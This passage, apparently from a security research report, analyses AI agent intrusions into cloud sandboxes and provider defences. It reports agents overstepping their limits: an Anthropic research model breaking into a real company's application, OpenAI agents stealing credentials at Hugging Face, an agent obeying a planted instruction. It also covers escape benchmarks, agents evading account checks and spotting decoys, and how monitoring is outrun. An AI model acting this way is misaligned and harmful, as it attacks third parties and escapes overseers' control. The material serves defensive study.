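
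In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real. A person chose JadePuffer's target, as Walton said, but nobody chose this company for the model, which shows that an agent can also select a target itself.

Anthropic could easily identify the agent in these cases because it had complete records of what its models did. The targets were also real, so these cases are better evidence about the security of ordinary organisations than most of Sysdig's. But six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to how often an attacker's agent would succeed, because an attacker would give the agent a real target and would not tell it that everything was a simulation. Anthropic had also turned off the filters and monitoring it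 uses in its products, which it says would have blocked the behaviour.

The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, which is the most worrying part. Assumption 6, that people can respond before serious damage is done, fails if nobody knows an intruder is there.

### Comparing the cases

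| Case | How investigators identified an agent | Target | Assumption tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| marimo, April | They didn't; Sysdig judged the attacker to be a person | Decoy | 2 |
| marimo, 10 May | Improvised steps and a planning note | Not disclosed; possibly a decoy | 4 |
| marimo, 29 May | It followed a hidden instruction | Probably a decoy | 4 |
| JadePuffer, first attack | Fast corrections, annotated code and a response to planted text | Probably a decoy, then a victim's server | 4, and whether operators had fixed old flaws |
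| JadePuffer, return visit | Repeated revisions after a failed download | The same probable decoy | 4 |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic's own records | Real organisations | 4, 5 and 6 |

Sysdig sells software for detecting intrusions and chose which ones to publish. Its published evidence is detailed but hard for others to check. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that the account of JadePuffer comes from a single vendor.

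Decoys introduce a different bias. Researchers make them easy to enter and often leave credentials where an attacker will look, so an agent will probably get further in a decoy than on a well-run machine. Decoys also attract attackers who scan the internet for easy targets, while an agent that spent weeks on one carefully chosen provider might never encounter a decoy.

Sysdig's methods are also best at detecting careless agents. If an operator told an agent not to write notes in its commands and to ignore instructions in error messages, Sysdig would have less evidence. Sysdig could also make the opposite mistake and attribute an intrusion to an agent when a person was running code that a model had written earlier. Nobody knows which error is more common. But Anthropic's review shows that agents can break into real companies without anyone there noticing, so the published cases probably leave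 out some successful attacks.

### Whether an agent has crossed between tenants

None of these cases shows an agent reaching another tenant by breaking through the isolation boundary. The agents that reached a host on 29 May and in JadePuffer's return visit used a management interface that the container should not have been able to reach, and Clark mentions no other customers on either machine. At Hugging Face, the agents reached customers' data mainly through shared workers and stolen credentials. The closest example is probably the PwnEscape attack on Vercel's sandboxes, but Vercel had invited it by offering a prize.

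This is only mildly reassuring. A decoy that holds no other customers' workloads can't reveal attacks between customers, and a provider that discovered such an attack in its own service might not disclose it. The agents also had easier routes, and if operators close those, more agents will probably try to break the isolation between customers.

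## How providers detect and respond to abuse

An agent that attacks from a rented account has to open the account and keep it open long enough to find a way out of its sandbox. Assumption 5 is that abusive accounts are costly to open and look different from ordinary ones. Assumption 6 is that people can respond before serious damage is done. Criminals were testing both assumptions long before AI agents existed, mostly to get free computing, and they often succeeded.

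### From sign-up to shutdown

Most providers start with a sign-up form that may ask for an email address, a phone number or a payment card, and they may want proof of identity before accepting a large order. One customer can get through this in minutes, but someone opening a thousand accounts needs a thousand sets of whatever the form requires, which is the source of the cost in assumption 5. A card check can confirm that a card works without showing that it belongs to the person entering the number.

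Providers limit what new accounts can do, often by starting them on a small quota and raising it once the customer has paid a few bills. But competition for customers encourages providers to give new accounts more, as Google does with free credit and automatic GPU quota.

While a job runs, the provider can monitor its spending, processor use and network connections without opening the customer's files. This works well for detecting cryptocurrency mining, which keeps a processor busy for hours, and fairly well for detecting scanning, which connects to many addresses. It works badly for detecting an agent that is studying its own sandbox, because reading settings and testing permissions take little computing and may send nothing over the network.

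Reports from outsiders alert providers to some of the abuse that monitoring misses. A company under attack can look up which provider owns the IP address the attack comes from and complain to that provider's abuse team, which then has to decide whether the complaint is genuine. But outsiders may have nothing to report when a tenant attacks a neighbour on the same host.

Finally, a person or a program suspends the account, and the customer may be able to appeal. Google automates takedowns by default, while smaller GPU hosts such as Runpod and Modal promise less. Google's notebook service, Colab, has long banned cryptocurrency mining and the use of several accounts to get around its limits. The ban on multiple accounts lets Google close linked accounts without showing that each one did harm.

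### Cryptocurrency mining on free tiers

Mining cryptocurrency on rented machines usually loses money because the computing costs more than the coins are worth, but it becomes profitable when someone else pays. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes a campaign called PURPLEURCHIN that mined using free trials from GitHub, Heroku and other services that build and run software. The operators had more than 130 images on Docker Hub, a public store of packaged programs, and regularly switched between accounts. Sysdig, where Morin worked, counted more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 accounts at a service called Buddy, according to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*.

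The campaign was much larger than that. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* analysed more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operation and identified over 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. The two counts may cover different periods, but they suggest that Sysdig had seen only about one in 50 of the Heroku accounts. The operators were most active in November 2022, the month after Sysdig exposed the campaign, when they opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

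Payment checks didn't stop the operators either. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid bills, including one for $190, and concluded that the operators had used fake or stolen cards for some of the accounts. They used each account until its time or money ran out, then abandoned it. They also split the operation into separate containers, so that if a provider shut one down, the rest could keep running.

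MalwareTips' *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts* quotes Morin's estimate that a provider would lose more than $100,000 for every coin of the cryptocurrency Monero that the attackers mined. A coin was then worth $146, so by that estimate the attackers gained less than 15 cents for every $100 they cost the provider. The provider would likewise pay for the computing used in an agent's failed attempts to escape from free accounts.

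Heroku ended its free plans in November 2022 and gave fraud and abuse as a reason. It had announced the decision in August, before Sysdig's report, so it was probably reacting to free-tier abuse in general. Ending the plans removed the target but also took free hosting away from honest users.

PURPLEURCHIN is strong evidence against the first half of assumption 5, at least for free accounts. Its operators used ordinary automation that had to be written for particular sign-up forms and repaired when those forms changed. An agent that can read an unfamiliar form needs less of this writing and repair, so a provider would gain less by changing its forms.

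Cryptocurrency mining is a weaker test of assumption 6. A miner earns by the hour, so closing its account after a day removes most of the account's value. An agent trying to reach other customers' data may need to succeed only once, and closing its account afterwards doesn't undo the theft.

### How fast hosts act on abuse

No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly GPU clouds or notebook services act on abuse reports. The closest studies cover websites, stored files and software packages.

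*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked malicious PDF files for 13 months. The files lasted longest on *object storage*, a cloud service for keeping files, where they stayed online for six months on average. Attackers kept uploading new files to the same hosts, so the abuse of a host lasted longer, about nine months on average. These figures measure how long files stayed online, not how long staff took to act after a complaint, and many of the files may never have been reported.

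*INFERMAL* (2025) studies domain names that attackers registered for malicious use. The researchers measure time from when a blocklist adds a malicious address, check the address again within minutes, and keep checking for a month. For some of the domains, they also notify the registrar, the company that registered the name. Comparing these domains with the rest could show how much a direct complaint speeds up the response. However, a registrar has an easier decision than a cloud host because it can disable a name without interrupting a customer's running work.

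Companies' own response-time figures usually leave out the time before anyone complains. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) criticises the reports that European law requires from online platforms because their median response times are measured from when the platform is notified. The platforms also count in different ways and don't let outsiders check the data. A cloud provider's promise to answer reports within a day would also ignore the time before a report arrives. If an agent finishes in an hour, the whole attack can take place before anyone reports it.

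Complaints can also reach the wrong company. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers about 1.36 million domains used in attacks. Two internet addresses each served more than 230,000 of them, largely because attackers put their sites behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for its customers and hides where their sites are hosted. A victim who reports a Cloudflare address reaches Cloudflare before the company that hosts the attacker's machine. Blocking the address could also cut off legitimate sites that share it. The study concludes that misuse on this scale calls for automated takedowns, coordinated between hosts and the researchers who track attacks.

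Even a quick shutdown may achieve little if the attacker can start again. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines two police takedowns of *booters*, services that knock websites offline for a fee. All 11 booters whose domains police seized in the second takedown came back under similar names, after a median of 42 hours, and some returned in about one hour. After registering a new domain, operators typically took two hours to get the service running on it. The researchers think the operators had prepared better for the second takedown than for the first.

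Removing malicious code or accounts can also destroy evidence. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) tracked a campaign of malicious packages written in the Go programming language through Google's public package index. Monitoring GitHub alone would have missed part of the campaign, because repositories tend to disappear when GitHub suspends or deletes them. GitHub eventually removed 684 malicious repositories, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 malicious package versions. Similarly, a cloud provider that closes an account without keeping a record of the payment details and programs involved will find it harder to recognise the same attacker's next account.

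### Agents that open accounts

In 2025, AISI introduced RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Some of its tasks resemble opening a cloud account, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

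The models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and that the models would probably fail in real conditions. The 60% figure also averages many tasks, so it isn't a success rate for identity checks. These results are mostly of historical interest because the models tested are more than a year old.

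The Anthropic test described earlier provides a newer result from a real sign-up form. Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on PyPI. It had no money to get a phone number, so it found an email provider that didn't ask for one. The phone check protected only the company that used it. An agent may also avoid sign-up checks altogether. The agents tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) obtained computing power by taking over vulnerable machines.

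Some providers now want agents to open accounts. In April 2026, Cloudflare began letting an agent create an account, start a paid subscription and deploy a program on its user's behalf (Cloudflare, 2026). A person must still accept the terms of service. The payment company Stripe vouches for the user's identity and gives Cloudflare a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider.

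This could be safer than giving an agent a credit card. Stripe may know more about a customer than Cloudflare would learn from a sign-up form, and the spending limit caps any unpaid bill. But Cloudflare is relying on Stripe's identity check. Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users could take Stripe's place, and those platforms may check their users less carefully.

In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque announced accounts that an agent can use without signing up. Cloudflare deletes them after 60 minutes unless a person claims them. The time limit restricts what an abuser can do with one account, and Cloudflare says the accounts have other limits. But closing an abusive account is a weak penalty if the attacker can get another without signing up.

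The second half of assumption 5 is also doubtful. Providers could once assume that an account was probably abusive if software opened it and started deploying code seconds later. Now such an account may belong to a paying customer whose coding agent is working as intended. Providers can still look at what an agent does, such as whether it keeps testing permissions that its task doesn't need.

Separate actions are also harder to link when an attacker spreads them over many network addresses, as in the first marimo intrusion. A provider counting requests per address would have seen almost nothing unusual.

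### An illustration: success before capture

*All the numbers in this illustration are invented.* Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts to get out of its sandbox. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, the provider catches the agent and closes the account with probability *d*. Otherwise the agent tries again. Attempts that end in neither success nor capture only prolong the contest, so the chance that the agent succeeds before the provider catches it is

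s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds (*s* = 0.001). If the provider catches one failed attempt in a hundred (*d* = 0.01), the agent has about a 9% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If the provider catches one in ten (*d* = 0.1), that chance falls to about 1%.

An attacker with 20 accounts is much more likely to succeed if the provider treats each account separately. The chance that at least one account succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^20, where *p* is the chance that a single account succeeds.

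| Share of failed attempts the provider catches | One account | 20 unlinked accounts | 20 accounts that the provider closes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 9% | About 85% | About 9% |
| 10% | About 1% | About 18% | About 1% |

In the last column, the provider recognises that the accounts belong to one attacker and closes all of them the first time it catches one. The attack then ends at the first detection or the first success, however many accounts the attacker has opened. At the lower detection rate, linking the accounts helps the provider more than catching ten times as many failed attempts would.

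The figures for unlinked accounts rest on the strong assumption that each account succeeds or fails independently. Twenty copies of one model will probably try similar attacks on the same software. If only one platform in ten has a flaw that the model can exploit, opening more accounts on a randomly chosen platform can't raise the chance of success above 10%. Detection isn't independent either, because catching one account may teach the provider's staff what to look for in the others, or its monitoring may miss a behaviour that all 20 share. Within one account, the chance of success may also change between attempts as the agent learns from its failures and the provider grows more suspicious.

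The formula doesn't include speed because it assumes that detecting the agent ends the attack immediately. In practice, a program raises an alert and a person may take time to act on it. If the agent can make another 100 attempts in that time, it gains an extra chance of success of about 9.5%. With *d* at 0.1, its total chance for one account rises from about 1% to about 10%, which cancels the benefit of the better detection.

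That delay needn't be long. On their busiest day inside Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took about one recorded action every 11 seconds. If each attempt were a single action, 100 attempts would take about 18 minutes at that rate. Hugging Face's system failed to alert the on-call team, so the delay there was much longer. Assumption 6 is therefore weak wherever a person has to approve each suspension.

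### Identification rules for cloud customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January of that year that would require American providers of *infrastructure as a service*, or rented computing, to verify the identity of foreign customers. The United States doesn't appear to have adopted a final rule. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had asked for comments on an earlier outline in September 2021. For the 2024 version, it sought views on minimum standards for verification and on the records providers would have to keep.

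The Department of Commerce's proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for AI cloud providers appears not to have been enacted. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but the entry relies on a copy of the text from March 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) doesn't mention the rule. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the law firm covered only selected actions. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* also describes the rule as only a possibility, although VOVE ID sells identity checks and would have a commercial reason to announce a binding requirement.

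Newer bills in Congress deal mostly with a gap in export controls. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but generally don't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips remotely. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security control such rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and a Senate vote was still pending in late July.

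The Remote Access Security Act might lead to identity checks indirectly, because a provider that had to refuse certain foreign customers would need to learn more about all of its customers. But the Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by the policy institute IAPS. It leaves out managed platforms, which could include many serverless GPU platforms and hosted notebooks. IAPS recommends adding them because customers can train models on them too.

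Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The department might then notice the same customer causing trouble at several companies. But the bill's sponsors are mainly concerned with China, and a voluntary report is unlikely to stop an attack that takes an hour.

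Even a final identification rule would have limited effect on assumption 5. It would cover only foreign customers of American companies, not American attackers or foreign providers. It would also do little to stop an agent that hijacks a verified customer's workload, as OpenAI's agents did with an application on Modal. It would help most against mass sign-ups. An operation like PURPLEURCHIN would have needed many convincing identities instead of many email addresses, though stolen identities might still have worked.

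### The costs of stricter checks

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of the proposed identity rule but argued that the rule would be ineffective. The rule would also reach many small companies. Most members of i2Coalition, the trade group that filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses. A small GPU host has fewer staff than Google or Amazon to check documents. Its customers would lose some privacy, and it would have to protect a new store of their identity records from attackers.

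Some companies objected that they already had measures against misuse. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* also reports a warning that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks. Attackers could move too, which would reduce abuse on American providers but also make those providers less likely to notice it.

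False suspensions are harder to weigh because there seems to be no public figure for how often they happen to cloud customers. Suppose the provider in the illustration raised *d* from 0.01 to 0.1 by making its alarms more sensitive, and the new alarms wrongly suspended one honest customer in a thousand. A service with a million customers would interrupt a thousand of them, some in the middle of long GPU jobs. Their appeals would probably go to the same staff who investigate real attacks.

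Security researchers would be among the customers most likely to be wrongly flagged, because they run attack code on purpose and an automated system may not be able to tell their work from a crime. Commercial models made this mistake when they refused to help Hugging Face's investigators. A provider could approve such customers in advance, but approved accounts would still need monitoring, because the Modal application that OpenAI's agents hijacked was part of a security test.

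Sign-up checks affect students and independent researchers more because they may have no payment card or company to vouch for them, and they depend most on free tiers. Researchers outside the United States would also face the proposed identity rule. A provider can reduce this burden by checking little when someone wants to run a small program and more when they want a GPU or unrestricted outbound access. A patient attacker could still start small, but each of 20 useful accounts would be harder to get, and most students would be unaffected.

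## What stronger isolation and faster response achieve

Stricter sign-up checks keep some attackers out, but an operator still needs defences against those who get in, including any who hijack an honest customer's workload. Engineers have measured the effect of many of these defences on speed and memory use. Far fewer engineers have tested them against an attacker, and several of those tests come from companies that sell the product they tested.

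### MicroVMs and user-space kernels

MicroVMs and user-space kernels expose less of the host's code to tenants, so an operator relies less on assumption 1, that escape flaws are rare and hard to find.

Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports a rerun of SandboxEscapeBench, the 18 escapes that Marchand and colleagues built for ordinary containers. Edera runs each workload in a small virtual machine on Xen, a hypervisor separate from the Linux kernel. Edera blocked 16 of the 18 scenarios outright and lists one more, a kernel attack, as mitigated. In the remaining scenario, an operator had given the workload access to the host's files, and the testers could read and change them. Edera treats this as the operator's mistake, much as gVisor's developers do.

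Edera was testing its own product, and it ran only 14 of the scenarios live and assessed the other four on paper. Some of the escapes also depend on runc or old kernels, which Edera doesn't use. The rerun therefore confirms that a different boundary removes these particular weaknesses, but it can't show how many flaws the new boundary has. In a second test, which is more informative about such flaws, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside a workload and the product's documentation, and told it to break out. The model worked for days and failed. But this was a single attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview has since clearly outperformed that model at container escapes.

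Independent tests are scarce. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. The closest to an outside test of a microVM is Dinaburg's, in which an agent crashed the host but could not escape Firecracker. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* argues that the crash was possible because a Firecracker guest still reaches KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Edera has a product to sell, but the explanation fits what Dinaburg saw. Trail of Bits, where Dinaburg works, has audited Edera and reported no high-priority problems, although readers have to request the full audit.

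*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server. The filter around Firecracker let it make 55 kinds of system call to the host, and gVisor's allowed 84. Daytona's containers, which use runc, had no such filter by default. Of 14 kernel features linked to past flaws, a tenant could reach 5 under gVisor, 7 under E2B (which uses Firecracker), 11 under Daytona and 12 under Arrakis, another microVM product. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM the flaw may be in the tenant's own kernel. Still, the difference between E2B and Arrakis suggests that buyers shouldn't assume all microVMs are equally strong.

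The products differed even more in how quickly they adopted fixes. The underlying software's developers usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw, but products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt it. People who installed E2B on their own machines got a version of Firecracker that E2B had not updated for 399 days. Judging by its number, that version lacks the fix for the flaw that Anthropic reported in Firecracker's optional PCI support. The version behind E2B's hosted service isn't public. The study did not cover attacks between tenants.

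Stronger isolation can be expensive for very short jobs. Segarra and colleagues replayed a minute of real serverless traffic and estimated how many servers each kind of isolation would need.

| Measurement | Plain process | Firecracker | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to answer a request once running | 0.12 ms | 0.24 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Requests per second on one server, each in a new sandbox | 4,310 | 43 | 9 |
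| Servers needed for the same traffic | 1 | 100 | 500 |

This is close to a worst case, because every request started a new sandbox and then did almost no work. Segarra and colleagues were also presenting a competing design, which needed five servers. Starting Firecracker from a saved snapshot cut its peak memory use by 83% but did not raise the number of requests a server could handle. For a GPU job that runs for an hour, the start-up overhead would hardly matter.

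*Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), a study of interference between neighbours, reports that for memory-heavy work gVisor was slower than a plain container from the start, and that both slowed down further as up to seven busy neighbours joined them. Firecracker took longer to start but then kept a steady speed, which may also leave less of a signal for side channels.

gVisor has a further cost in engineers' time, since its version of Linux doesn't behave exactly like the original. gVisor (2026) describes how Tencent, which runs it at very large scale, uses AI to sort failures into gVisor bugs, missing features, timing problems and faulty tests.

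### Dedicated hosts and divided GPUs

A dedicated host removes co-location, so the customer no longer relies on assumption 3, that hardware leaks aren't worth pursuing. This needs no experiment to confirm, because an attacker on a different machine can't share a cache with the victim. If an attacker crashes a host, only the customers on that host lose their work. However, a dedicated host costs more than ten times as much as serverless computing, and it doesn't protect against an over-powerful key in the provider's control plane, such as the one in CosmosEscape.

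The evidence for dividing a GPU in hardware is weaker, because there are known leaks between partitions and containers still share the host driver. An NVIDIA card also divides into at most seven partitions, which limits how many tenants can share its cost.

### Confidential computing

In *confidential computing*, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory while the machine is using it, with keys the host never receives. A signed report from the hardware lets the customer check which software is running before sending it any secrets. Newer NVIDIA cards extend this protection to the GPU.

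The technique deals with assumption 1 from the victim's side. An attacker who escapes and takes over the host still can't read a protected neighbour's memory, but can shut the neighbour down. The technique doesn't make escape any harder, so a provider that gives its customers confidential machines still has to protect the host from those customers.

The measured slowdown from confidential computing varies widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that a well-configured language model ran about 1 to 3% slower on NVIDIA's B200 cards, while unmodified software could run 30 to 40% slower. Calculation on the card was as fast as before, but each instruction sent to it took about 12 microseconds longer through the encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4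 times as long, but only 4% longer when the program sent the instructions as one batch. Training on eight cards was 10 to 13% slower because the cards had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed.

The slowdown was larger on an older card, the NVIDIA H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on Google Cloud and found that confidential mode reduced their total output by about 15% and 17%. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower speed.) Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. Neither team tested whether the protection works.

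Start-up time is a bigger problem for serverless platforms. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) measured about 18 seconds to start a confidential virtual machine and 6.5 seconds for an ordinary one. Both are far above the one-second delay that Wu and colleagues thought notebook users would accept. AMD's processors also limit a host to about 500 confidential virtual machines.

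Bodea and colleagues designed a system called Omega to avoid this overhead by running many AI agents inside one confidential machine. A new agent starts in about a tenth of a second, and the agents use roughly a tenth as much memory as they would in separate confidential machines. Each step of an agent's work took 36% longer on average in Omega than in containers with unprotected GPUs.

Omega also checks each agent's use of tools against a list of rules. The researchers planted instructions meant to trick agents into five kinds of harmful action, such as leaking private data. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time without the rules and never with them, although stopping one kind of attack still required the user to refuse a suspicious action. The researchers had written rules to match the attacks, so a perfect score was likely. The checks added less than 2.5% to the time for each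 request. Blocking an action didn't always get the agent back to its proper task. The best model called the right tool 99% of the time without planted instructions, 71% with them, and 81% with them and the rules on.

Omega saves memory by putting agents that don't trust each other back on a shared platform. Hardware privilege levels inside the confidential machine are meant to protect that platform from the agents, but the prototype didn't include them. Bodea and colleagues estimated that they would slow agents by no more than 0.03%. That estimate doesn't measure how well the privilege levels would withstand an attack, and the design doesn't cover side-channel or denial-of-service attacks. For now, Omega is good evidence that confidential computing can run agents efficiently, but its evidence that it would contain a hostile agent is weak.

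*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) keeps one confidential machine per agent and adds a second to supervise it. The second machine holds the agent's credentials, handles all its network and file access and keeps the logs. An agent that takes over its own machine, or even the host, still can't change the rules or delete the logs. Network throughput between the agent and its supervisor was 51 to 70% lower than when both ran in one machine. The researchers think this would barely affect most agents but might slow a job that loads large datasets. They measured this on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware, and they did not test the design against an attacking agent.

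### Blocked connections and short-lived credentials

Blocking outbound access makes assumption 4 less important, because a stolen key is less useful to an intruder who can't connect to the service that accepts it. Blocking also makes it harder for the intruder to take data out.

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tested this defence alongside a microVM by running three copies of a coding agent. The first ran in a microVM with open outbound access, the second in an ordinary container whose network rules allowed only one destination, and the third with both protections. The researchers then tried to send the workload's secrets to an outside listener and, separately, to use a known kernel flaw to affect another container on the host.

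| Attack | MicroVM only | Network rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw | Blocked | Reached another container | Blocked |

Red Hat sells the microVM product, but it published a result in which that product failed when used on its own. The test was small. The researchers launched both attacks themselves, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have found a way around the rules.

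Agents find ways around such rules when a permitted service has a connection of its own, as OpenAI's package service did. Smaller gaps can also be enough. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked web connections but still allowed lookups of website names, which could carry a user's data out. OpenAI closed the gap in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it. Rules that list what is forbidden are especially easy to get around. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of banned commands, in which automated searches found ways around 69 to 99% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted destinations is safer, but it takes work to maintain on a notebook service whose users want hundreds of packages.

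Short-lived credentials also reduce an operator's dependence on assumption 4. An intruder may still steal a key, but it soon stops working. Early expiry would have helped OpenAI on 19 July, when agents reused a key that earlier agents had stolen. It would have done little in the first marimo intrusion, where the attacker copied the database within six minutes of first using the stolen cloud credentials. At the pace of OpenAI's agents on their busiest day, an intruder could take about 80 actions with a 15-minute key and more than 300 with a one-hour key.

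No controlled study seems to have measured how much damage shorter key lifetimes prevent. They mainly burden developers, whose programs have to keep renewing their keys and may stop if a renewal fails. Rashidi's review includes a design called PORTICO that withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it. That should suit fast agents better than a fixed lifetime, but an agent can still misuse a permission during the subtask.

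### Decoys and automatic shutdown

A decoy credential is a fake key that gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. Decoys and automatic shutdown are meant to support assumption 6, that people can respond before serious damage is done. Decoys also help with the second half of assumption 5, because they can expose an account that otherwise looks ordinary.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys separately from ordinary repairs. An AI agent attacked a small data service that leaked a real key, and it stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. After the leak was repaired, it stole none in 20 sessions. It also stole none in 20 sessions when a decoy key was put where the real one had been. The decoy therefore prevented no additional thefts, but it let the system identify and cut off the agent in 19 of those 20 sessions.

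The decoy's position mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the leak open and put decoys elsewhere, and the agent ignored the decoys and took the real key. The agents ran on small models, so agents running on stronger models might behave differently.

In a test on Google Cloud, an automated system refused an attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of a login to a decoy server, even though the attacker held a valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests without interruption. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. Much of the difference is that nobody in the Google Cloud test had to decide whether an alert was real.

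That decision still matters when honest customers use agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but picked up the decoy, used it instead and lost its access. AI agents may use whatever credential looks helpful, so the use of a decoy is weaker evidence of an intruder than security teams have long assumed. Ghifiardi's system blocked a client for 15 minutes and then let it back in. A short block seems a sensible compromise because it stops a fast attack while someone investigates and harms an innocent customer less than closing the account would.

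Decoys may also become less effective as attackers learn to recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an agent identified well-known open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions explained what to look for, and 19% of the time otherwise. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face intrusion, recommends using many decoys and argues in a post for SANS that agents can't easily tell them from real systems, but that depends on what the agent knows. Custom decoys should be harder to spot, though they cost more to make and maintain.

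The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a confirmed attacker busy by sending its later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so that a working attack harms only the copy. It can't help until it has recognised the attacker.

### Are existing practices enough?

In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar argues on behalf of the security company Sophos that the agents in the July intrusion used familiar methods and that familiar practices still work against them. McKerchar recommends that operators block whole types of attack instead of racing to patch each flaw, protect credentials, and leave fewer routes between sensitive systems and the internet. The SANS Internet Storm Center takes a similar view and recommends minimal permissions and short-lived credentials.

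Both pieces date from July, and some of their evidence is now weaker. The SANS Internet Storm Center pointed to tests in which the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of exploitation tasks, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest network in every run. Existing detection tools did catch the attack, as McKerchar noted, but the agents ran commands at Hugging Face for about 46 hours before anyone cut them off.

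People on the other side think speed and volume call for new designs. Abdollahi and colleagues want supervision to keep working even when an agent takes over the machine it runs on. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* argues that a defender may not be able to patch before a fast attacker arrives. Lee, who thinks most response plans assume an attacker who pauses and tires, wants organisations to decide in advance who may shut an agent down.

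The type of flaw agents use has also changed. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* points out that no escape in the first version of SandboxEscapeBench used a new flaw. Timely patching and careful configuration would therefore have stopped all of those escapes, but not the last escape by Dinaburg's agent.

The table compares how three defences would deal with three common failures, which show where each side is right. The entries for the kernel flaw and the credential under the first two defences are consistent with Red Hat's test. The rest are inferences from the incidents and Ghifiardi's experiments.

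| Failure | MicroVM | Blocked outbound connection | Automatic suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the kernel | Usually stops it, because the attacker controls only their own virtual machine | Doesn't stop the escape | Helps only if something raises an alarm before the escape |
| An exposed credential | Doesn't stop it | Stops the workload from using the key on blocked services or sending it out; no help if the key works on a permitted service | Limits the damage if unusual use raises an alarm and the system also cancels the key |
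| A customer's application that requires no login | Doesn't stop entry, but confines the intruder to that customer's machine | Doesn't stop entry, but keeps the intruder from attacking others from there | Can end the intrusion, but also takes an honest customer's service offline |

No defence stops all three attacks. Only the microVM reliably deals with the kernel flaw, but it barely helps with the credential. Blocking outbound access would have helped most with the open Modal application in July. Suspension can help against all three, but it depends on an alarm, and a kernel attack may finish without triggering one.

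The table omits the best remedies for two of the failures. Giving the credential fewer permissions makes it less useful to a thief, and requiring a login closes the open application to strangers. Both are old, inexpensive practices, which supports McKerchar's view, but they have to be in place everywhere. If a platform had 10,000 customers and 99.9% of them configured their applications correctly (invented figures), ten would still have open applications, and an agent could find them by checking all 10,000.

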